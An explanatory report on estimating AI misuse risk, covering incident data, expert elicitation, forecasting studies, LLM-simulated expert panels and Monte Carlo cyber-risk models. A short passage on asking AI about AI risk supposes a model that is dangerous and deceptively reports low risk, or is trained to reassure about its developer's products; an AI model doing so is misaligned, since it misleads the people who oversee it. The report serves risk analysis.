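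A model that gets stuck at the first step of an attack has the same success rate, zero, as one that gets stuck just before the last step, so the number of steps completed is usually a better guide to how the next model will perform. Astra's perfect score was not the probability of a real attack succeeding, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

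The least certain step is often the one from a bad output to actual harm. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses would do so 1,000 times a day at a billion uses a day, or 365,000 times a year. If one in 10 million of those answers leads to a serious attack, the expected number of attacks is about 0.04 a year. If one in 100,000 does, it is about 3.7. Better sampling might narrow the rate of dangerous answers to within a factor of ten, but it can't narrow the rate at which they lead to attacks. To estimate that, an analyst would have to study attackers and their targets. Even then, a few very large attacks might account for most of the losses.

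### Incident records

Records of real incidents cover all of these steps at once, which makes them valuable even when they are incomplete. Analysts can draw on databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker and on reports from security companies. These sources mostly count harms without counting the uses that could have caused them. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 300 in a year while use of AI grows sixfold, incidents per use have halved, but an official without the figure for use would see only that incidents had tripled. California will publish a yearly incident report from 2027, but analysts will be able to calculate rates from it only if developers also disclose how much people use their systems.

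Many incidents never reach a database. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures. Under-reporting also makes an absence of reported accidents weaker evidence of safety. If a regulator receives no reports of a certain accident over 1,000 years of combined operation, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 per 1,000 years when operators report every accident, but 15 per 1,000 years when they report one in five. A new legal duty to report can make accidents appear to be increasing when their rate has not changed.

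Reports of attacks often lack details a risk model needs, such as which tools the criminals used or which step the AI system helped with. Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, so it is hard to check a risk model against past losses.

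When investigators can't always tell whether AI was involved, an analyst can at least report a range. Suppose they examine 100 attacks on hospitals, find that criminals used AI in 20, rule it out in 10 and can't tell in the other 70. The share of attacks that involved AI is then between 20% and 90%. Counting only the confirmed cases gives the minimum, 20%. Excluding the unresolved attacks gives 67%, which is right only if AI was as common in those attacks as in the resolved ones. Even confirming that criminals used AI doesn't establish that it made a difference, because they might have succeeded without it.

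## Estimating probabilities by expert judgement

An analyst can't learn from incident records how many attacks would have failed without AI, or from testing a model how many people will try to misuse it. To estimate such figures, the analyst has to ask people who know the subject, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. The same is true when an event has never happened or the model in question doesn't exist yet. Judgement is a poor substitute for good records where they exist. If drills show how often hospital staff stop an intruder, experts can add little except an opinion on whether next year will be different.

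Nuclear analysts have relied on experts for decades. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of parameters for NUREG-1150, a 1990 assessment of five US plants (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026). Many such studies use the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

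### Running an elicitation

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, use a variant of Delphi called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). An analyst might use it to estimate probabilities for the attacks on hospitals.

The panel should include people who have investigated break-ins, people who defend networks and people who have tested AI models, because few experts know all three subjects. The experts who agree to take part may not be typical. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine accepted. A large panel should be split into smaller groups, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

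The analyst must ask experts questions that somebody could later settle. "Will AI make attacks on hospitals much worse?" is too vague to settle. A better question is "During 2027, at how many of the region's 40 hospitals will attackers encrypt patient records for more than 24 hours, according to the health authority's register?" Some quantities in a risk model will never be observable, such as the success rate of a certain kind of attacker against a certain kind of defence. When asking about these, the analyst must specify every assumption that could change the answer, including how long the attacker has and how well the target defends itself.

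Experts should also see the base rate before they answer. If the register lists 12 such attacks on the 40 hospitals in five years, that is 12 in 200 hospital-years, or 6% per hospital per year. Experts can then argue about how much 2027 will differ from that record. However, they may stay too close to the base rate, so an error in it would distort all their answers.

Each expert then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when an analyst asks everyone for a 90% range. To compare the ranges, the analyst first adjusts them to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 4%, a highest value of 16% and a best estimate of 8%, with 60% confidence. To approximate a 90% range, the analyst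 can multiply the distance on each side of the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 2% to 20%.

Finally, the experts discuss their answers and reasons, then each privately gives a second set of estimates. The discussion is meant to let them share evidence and discover where they have read the question differently, not to make them agree. In one SaferAI workshop, an expert lowered their estimate for the easiest case from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion, while the other six experts finished between 25% and 29%.

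### Weighting experts by their accuracy

IDEA relies on discussion to improve the estimates. The statistician Roger Cooke's method, set out in a 1991 book, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the true answers to these questions, and each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each one. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and on each side of the middle value half of the time.

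Each expert gets two scores. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right in the long run would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The example below shows three invented experts after ten test questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

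| Expert | True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 20% |

Ben's ranges are narrow but miss the truth six times out of ten. Cleo's never miss, but they are so wide that they say little. Suppose the three then estimate the probability of a new kind of attack at 3%, 20% and 10%. Equal weights give an average of 11%, and Cooke's weights give 4.4%. (The full method combines whole distributions, not just best estimates.)

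With only ten test questions, an expert whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated still has a 26% chance of missing at least two. The test questions must also require the same skill as the real one. That is possible for ice sheets, where specialists can answer questions about past measurements. When 22 specialists estimated future sea-level rise using Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz's comparison with equal weights suggests that the performance weights made little difference to the middle estimate for 2050 under high warming. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to write test questions. A panel could answer questions about last year's cyberattacks, but someone who knows those well might still be a poor judge of an attack that has never happened.

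### Turning a test score into a probability

Developers produce many test scores but few probabilities of harm. An analyst can link the two by asking experts how likely a particular event is if an AI model can do a particular task. The test score then serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence about a parameter in the risk model. Once experts have answered for several scores, the analyst can use a new AI model's score to look up an estimate without convening them again.

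Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Their event was a criminal group creating and deploying malware, one step in an attack on a large US company that the group had already got into by fraudulent email. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that the researchers could rank by the fastest human team's solving time. They chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

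Seven of the twenty people invited gave estimates for the whole exercise, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misreading the question. The estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Much of that spread came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware development involves many tangled problems, and that success at isolated puzzles is weak evidence of ability at it. Lorenz and Fritz report that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. More precise Cybench scores would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the step more directly, for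 example in experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

They also acknowledge that ordering the puzzles from easy to hard may have encouraged people to raise their estimate each time. The experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the model. If a model would raise the chance of success from 25% to 50%, but only half of criminal groups could get past its safeguards, the average chance would be 37.5%.

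The largest study of this kind on biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts on world events) to estimate the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

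| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A forecaster who answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the virology test would contradict themselves by putting the chance of passing above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants did expect AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it within months of the survey.

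On a literal reading, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. Yet when the institute later asked a different panel a similar question, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new definition was slightly broader. Perhaps the new panel disagreed with the old one, or perhaps people decide that a test matters less once an AI model has passed it. A regulator that had written "1.5% if the test is passed" into a rule would have had to choose between the two panels.

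A conditional probability also doesn't show how much the condition itself changes the risk. If AI passed the virology test years early, that would be a sign of fast progress in general, so some of the extra risk in a forecaster's answer would come from other abilities. Removing virology knowledge from a model might therefore reduce the risk by much less than the table suggests.

The same approach works for economic damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concerns malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. Cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed AI had made it widely possible to develop the most powerful kind of exploit, one that takes over common software without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI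 ran this small pilot survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so it is more useful as an example of how to ask the question than as an estimate of the current risk.

### Forecasts that met a result

Researchers can occasionally check such judgements. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025.

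| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between groups could be due to chance. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

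By contrast, forecasters have underestimated AI progress on tests of ability. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and many smaller developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

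People have underestimated how fast AI would pass tests and, at least once, overestimated how much it would help beginners with a difficult manual task. An analyst who uses test scores to predict harm could make both mistakes. The errors may partly cancel out, but the analyst cannot rely on that.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. The typical member of either group did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask several people even if they can't agree.

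### How far forecasts of catastrophe disagree

The tournament's long-run forecasts are still unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most over AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although they had four months and cash incentives to do so.

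Some of the gap may come from who took part. Experts who spend months on a tournament about existential risk may well be more worried about it than those who decline. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

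More recent figures come from a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the answers changed a good deal when the panel had to assume a given pace of AI progress.

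| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Two experts could therefore give very different totals while agreeing about how dangerous any given kind of AI would be. An official should ask for the conditional forecasts too, because evidence about the pace of progress arrives every month.

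Definitions can matter even more than the choice of experts, so a regulator can't use a probability of "AI catastrophe" without knowing how the term was defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey from late 2025, which asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which helps explain why these estimates are so far above 0.3%. Cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year by one estimate, so the financial threshold is not very high. The institute's own panel gave a similar event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance by 2050.

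### Language models as estimators

Elicitation takes too much expert time for a large risk model. In SaferAI's cyber study, one ransomware scenario had ten parameters, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI ability. That required 50 sets of numbers from each expert for just one of the study's nine scenarios. The researchers therefore also gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructing it to answer as five different security specialists, and had one human expert look for implausible values.

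The simulated experts' probability estimates closely followed those of the human experts. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often predicted a much smaller increase from AI than the humans did. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap widened for more capable AI. They gave narrower ranges too. Murray and colleagues note that this difference was greatest where AI ability was highest, which is where wide ranges would be most appropriate.

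Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. An analyst can't check an estimate of an unobservable quantity against the truth, but can check whether the estimator has the properties a reliable one would need, such as accuracy on similar questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had simulated panels estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average over three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

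Estimates should also improve with good evidence. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' success largely disappeared. This shows that the panels used the information, and that much of their skill lay in knowing which AI models are strong. That knowledge is of limited help in judging how criminals would use the models.

A simpler check for consistency is whether the same question gets about the same answer twice. Another is whether a more capable AI model ever lowers the estimate of an attacker's chance of success. When Lorenz and Fritz gave simulated panels the malware questions from SaferAI's workshop, the panels' estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzles, as the human estimates had. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, far less than the two human groups differed from each other.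 Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same group's by 12.8 points and put the risk higher.

The choice of model therefore affects the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, Opus 4.1 predicted more additional attackers and attempts than the human experts did, whereas SaferAI's estimators had often predicted fewer. Giving a model different professional identities affects the estimates much less. In the first round, estimates from two identities on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same identity on two models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between identities shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models barely changed, so the estimates of five simulated experts running on one model are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

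Their stated ranges also measure uncertainty poorly. In the benchmark tests, they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. An analyst would learn more about the uncertainty by comparing models from different companies.

A simulated panel can still help improve a question before human experts see it. The briefing for the ransomware scenario listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. When asked about the payment, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With human experts, they would have had to reconvene the panel.

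### Asking AI about the risk from AI

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026. For a catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause that kills at least 10% of the world's population, the headline forecast, the median of four models, was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the human experts' answers to a similar question. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

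The dashboard also gave a probability of 0.01% for the next 12 months. Together with the 2030 figure, this implies that the annual risk will soon be about 14 times as high. Rapid progress could justify such a rise, but an official would want to see the argument for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for trusting these forecasts rests mainly on ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about current events. AI models matched superforecasters on it in July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, though the firm sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the comparison. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, on questions taken from prediction markets, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had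 clearly beaten the market price supplied with the question. None of these results tests a forecast about an unprecedented disaster in 2050. The tournament showed no relationship between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk, so even among humans, a good score on current events wouldn't show whose long-run forecast was right.

Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is also involves some circularity. Models learn from text that includes human forecasts of AI risk, so their estimates may match those of experts partly because they repeat these forecasts. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, and all four models on the dashboard at its launch came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could train its model, deliberately or not, to give reassuring answers about the developer's own products.

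Asking an AI model to estimate AI risks is circular, and the problem is worst for the risk that an AI system deceives people. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is both dangerous and willing to hide it, and that a safe model would report a low risk 90% of the time while a deceptive one would always do so. If the model reports a low risk, the probability that it is dangerous rises slightly, to 5.5%. The circularity matters much less for the chance that a criminal can write a convincing email, because the model has no obvious stake in the answer and people can test its estimates.

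### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. Neither is available for human extinction caused by AI, so an estimate of its probability is a personal opinion in the form of a number. The events are also too rare for anyone to establish who is good at forecasting them.

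The tournament and an accompanying survey of the public support them on the last point. In the survey, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff expected the format to sway experts and superforecasters less, but the researchers had not tested it on them, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

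One reply is that the objection applies most to a single figure for extinction and least to a narrow parameter that somebody could later check. Hospital attacks have a base rate, and experiments can measure the steps in an attack. Another reply is that officials make the judgement even if they don't state it. A regulator that permits a model's release is treating the risk as low enough, whether it writes "0.3%", "moderate" or nothing at all, but others can see what it assumed only if it gives a number.

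How reliable a forecast must be also depends on the policy it informs. Suppose a law on screening DNA orders would cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of a human-caused epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The law would be worth its cost if that chance were above 0.04% a year. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters knew the result of the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Most of them would therefore support the law, but at least a quarter would not, and the forecasts can't show who is right. If the law cost $10 million a year, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.002%, and at least three quarters would support it. Unreliable forecasts can thus be good enough to justify a cheap precaution, but they are a weak basis for a rule that permits a release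 at 0.009% and forbids it at 0.011%.

### Asking for the total or for its parts

SaferAI asks experts about narrow steps and calculates the total. Some researchers think it would be more accurate to describe the new AI model in detail and ask experts directly how much damage it will do in a year. Experts answering the broad question can allow for things that a simple risk model leaves out: more criminals take up any attack that pays well, hospitals improve their defences after heavy losses, and governments step in if the damage gets bad enough. They can also draw on everything they know about the AI model instead of one or two benchmark scores. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree with how the analyst combined the steps, and an analyst who only calculates the total would miss this.

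Defenders of narrow questions reply that a broad question leaves each expert to imagine a different scenario. SaferAI's participants made different assumptions about the attacker even when they considered a single step, and their assumptions could differ far more on a question about all cyberattacks. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they answered a question in parts, though none of the studies concerned AI.

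An analyst can ask both questions and use the difference between the answers. The event tree for hospitals predicted 7.2 successful attacks a year with AI. Suppose a panel that hasn't seen this figure gives a median estimate of 3, and most of its members explain that hospitals would buy better backups after the first two or three attacks. The tree has no branch for that response, so the analyst should add one. If the panel can't give a reason for its lower figure, the analyst has less cause to change the tree and should report both numbers.

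## Combining the estimates into a total risk

After estimating every step of a scenario, an analyst must combine the estimates into one figure for the risk. This takes only a few multiplications if the estimates are single numbers, but the method of combining them can matter as much as the estimates when ranges are wide, experts disagree and possible losses are larger than any on record. The cyber risk models that SaferAI published in December 2025 are the most complete attempt for AI so far.

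### Nine scenarios out of 560

Murray and colleagues built their scenarios from existing lists of five levels of attacker (from hobbyists to the best units of leading states), 16 infrastructure sectors and seven types of attack, which give 560 combinations. They removed near-duplicates and implausible combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid, and favoured attacks with a historical record. Nine scenarios remained: phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of access to company networks, flooding a website with traffic, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small power utilities, sabotage of large power utilities, and espionage by a state.

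They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the average increase in risk across the nine doesn't apply to cyberattacks in general.

Each model calculates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

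### The baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues published their full working for ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They started with about 700 gangs that rent ransomware from larger suppliers and assumed that 200 of these were skilled groups of about ten people. They estimated that 40% of the 200 attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

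Hardly anyone records failed attacks, so the number of attempts was harder to estimate. The researchers estimated 150 attempts a year from a group's working hours, 350 from its known successes, and 400 from the income it would need to stay together. They chose 200. The two higher figures assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the known successes would imply about 550 attempts instead of 350. An analyst who lowers the success rate should therefore usually raise the number of attempts, because the number of known successes hasn't changed.

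The damage estimate assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which averages out to $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million per successful attack, so the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

They checked the modelled damage against a separate figure, the $813 million in ransoms that victims paid worldwide in 2024. The model implies that these ten groups take about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade earned as much per person, ransoms would total about $600 million, which is reasonably close. But the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled damage.

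### Adding AI

The researchers then estimated each factor at two levels of AI ability. The table gives the most likely values for the same scenario, with 90% ranges in brackets. The estimates for the cases with AI came from experts simulated by a language model. The researchers calculated the success rates and yearly damage by multiplying the most likely values, as in the baseline.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves nearly all the test tasks |
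|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplied the risk by about two and a half, and AI that could solve nearly all the tasks would multiply it by almost six.

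The middle column uses the best results then available on two hacking tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles it attempted, and an OpenAI coding agent had found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench, a test built on real software. Such scores do not translate directly into a level of ability. Ranked from easiest to hardest, the five tasks the OpenAI agent solved were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The researchers added up the ranks and treated the agent as able to solve the easiest 14 tasks, although it had failed most of those and solved three much harder ones.

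Mythos Preview's and Astra's results on simulated networks show that AI in late 2026 is far more capable, so the right-hand column is now the better guide. Its figures may still be too low, because a test can't distinguish a model that barely solves every task from one that is much better.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying best guesses does not show how wrong the total might be. Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the multiplication many times with randomly drawn values. To draw those values, they turned each expert's range into a distribution. They used the beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For quantities, they used a related distribution called PERT, which runs from the lowest value to the highest and peaks at the most likely one. Its mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

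In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. Three invented runs might look like this.

| Groups | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 5% | $0.6 million | $12 million |
| 14 | 160 | 3% | $0.9 million | $60 million |
| 30 | 400 | 9% | $1.2 million | $1.3 billion |

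After enough runs, the share of results above a limit estimates the probability that expected damage exceeds it. Murray and colleagues used 100,000 runs. If 5% of those exceed a limit, random variation would rarely change that share by more than 0.15 percentage points. More runs make the simulation more precise, but they can't correct an expert's bad estimate.

In the ransomware scenario, 90% of the simulated results for the AI of October 2025 lay between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year, a range whose top is about 200 times its bottom. For AI that solves nearly all the tasks, 90% lay between $30 million and $2.9 billion a year.

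The first of these distributions peaks at $103 million, almost exactly the baseline figure, but its mean could be far higher because the distribution is lopsided. A lognormal distribution, a common lopsided curve, would have a mean of about $450 million if it covered the same range. Someone who compared only the peak with the baseline would conclude that AI had made no difference. Before comparing two totals, an official should check that both are means, both are peaks or both are products of best guesses.

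### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Risk rose again when the researchers assumed AI that could solve nearly all the tasks.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker. The researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, which gives a PERT mean of 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and the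 estimated risk drops by about a quarter.

Murray and colleagues needed a way to estimate how much each factor contributed to the increases when several changed at once. In the earlier hospital example, AI doubled the attempts and tripled the success rate, and some of the extra attacks required both changes. The researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the increases, which add up when the factors multiply. This method attributes 39% of the resulting sixfold rise in attacks to the doubling and 61% to the tripling. Applied to the best guesses for ransomware in October 2025, it attributes about 59% of the increase to the success rate, 20% to the number of groups, 13% to damage and 8% to attempts.

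No factor dominated across all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract the police and strain a group's equipment. The models showed no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move from small firms to large ones. The evidence for power utilities was mixed, as more attackers chose large targets but successful attacks on them rose less.

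Human experts estimated the AI factors only for ransomware against small firms. For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were on average within 6% of the humans', but for quantities such as the number of groups they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the numbers of groups, attempts and dollars per attack are each 55% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11. In some comparisons, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. The other eight models have no human estimates of AI's effect, so their increases in risk may well be too small.

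The nine totals also don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. By one estimate, global cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, and the ransomware baseline is about 0.02% of that. Some scenarios overlap too, because the criminals who sell access to networks sell it to ransomware groups. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and think the models are more useful for comparing risks and finding where a safeguard would help.

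### Which way the simplifications push the total

Most of the omissions that Murray and colleagues acknowledge probably make the total too low, but two raise it.

| Simplification | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No leak term for unlisted routes | Total too low |
| An attack does damage only if every step succeeds | Too low, since thieves who fail to encrypt files can still sell the data |
| The number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success | Average too low |
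| One family of distributions, with fixed upper limits | Average could be wrong in either direction; extreme values too rare |
| Only the experts' uncertainty varies | Average unaffected; chance of a very bad year too low |
| Criminals have full use of the AI despite its safeguards | Too high |
| Defenders don't respond | Too high |

A leak term matters most when the listed risk is small. If the listed routes give a 30% chance of a break-in and the leak term adds an independent 5% for unlisted routes, the total is 33.5%. But if the listed routes to a catastrophe have a combined probability of one in 10,000 and the leak term is one in 1,000, the leak term accounts for about ten elevenths of the total. An analyst might estimate the leak term from past incidents. If 10 of the last 50 serious attacks used a route that the model doesn't contain, the listed routes cover about 80% of attacks, and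 the analyst can divide the modelled number of attacks by 0.8. For a catastrophe with no past cases, the leak term is mostly a judgement. It also doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard, because it doesn't specify any steps to block.

Experts estimated each step's chance of success given success at the step before. This handles dependence better than plain multiplication, but it is enough only if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. Otherwise, the product is probably too low, for the same reason as in the hospital example with experts and novices.

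The choice of distribution can change both the average and the extremes. Suppose an expert's best guess for the number of attackers is 10 and the expert sees a 5% chance of more than 100. A PERT curve that starts at zero and fits these figures has a mean of about 40 and a maximum of about 200. A lognormal curve with a median of 10 and the same 5% chance has a mean of 27 but gives a 1% chance of more than 250 attackers.

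The simulation also leaves out chance. Its results show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage could vary from year to year. For small, frequent attacks the difference is minor. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, and chance would usually change that by less than a fifth. But an attack on a power grid that happens once in 50 years and costs $5 billion also averages $100 million a year. It costs nothing in 98% of years and at least $5 billion in the rest. To apply California's limit of $1 billion per incident, an official would need to know which of these two risks produced the average.

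A two-level simulation would separate uncertainty about the true rate of attacks from chance variation between years. An outer loop draws a possible value for the true rate, and an inner loop simulates many years at that rate. The analyst can then report, for example, 90% confidence that the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is below 2%. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep their model simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

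### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose a regulator limits the probability of a certain attack to 2% a year. One expert estimates the probability at 0.1% a year and another at 10%. The arithmetic average of the two estimates is 5.05%, which is over the limit. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 1%, which is under it. The choice of average therefore determines whether the combined estimate exceeds the limit.

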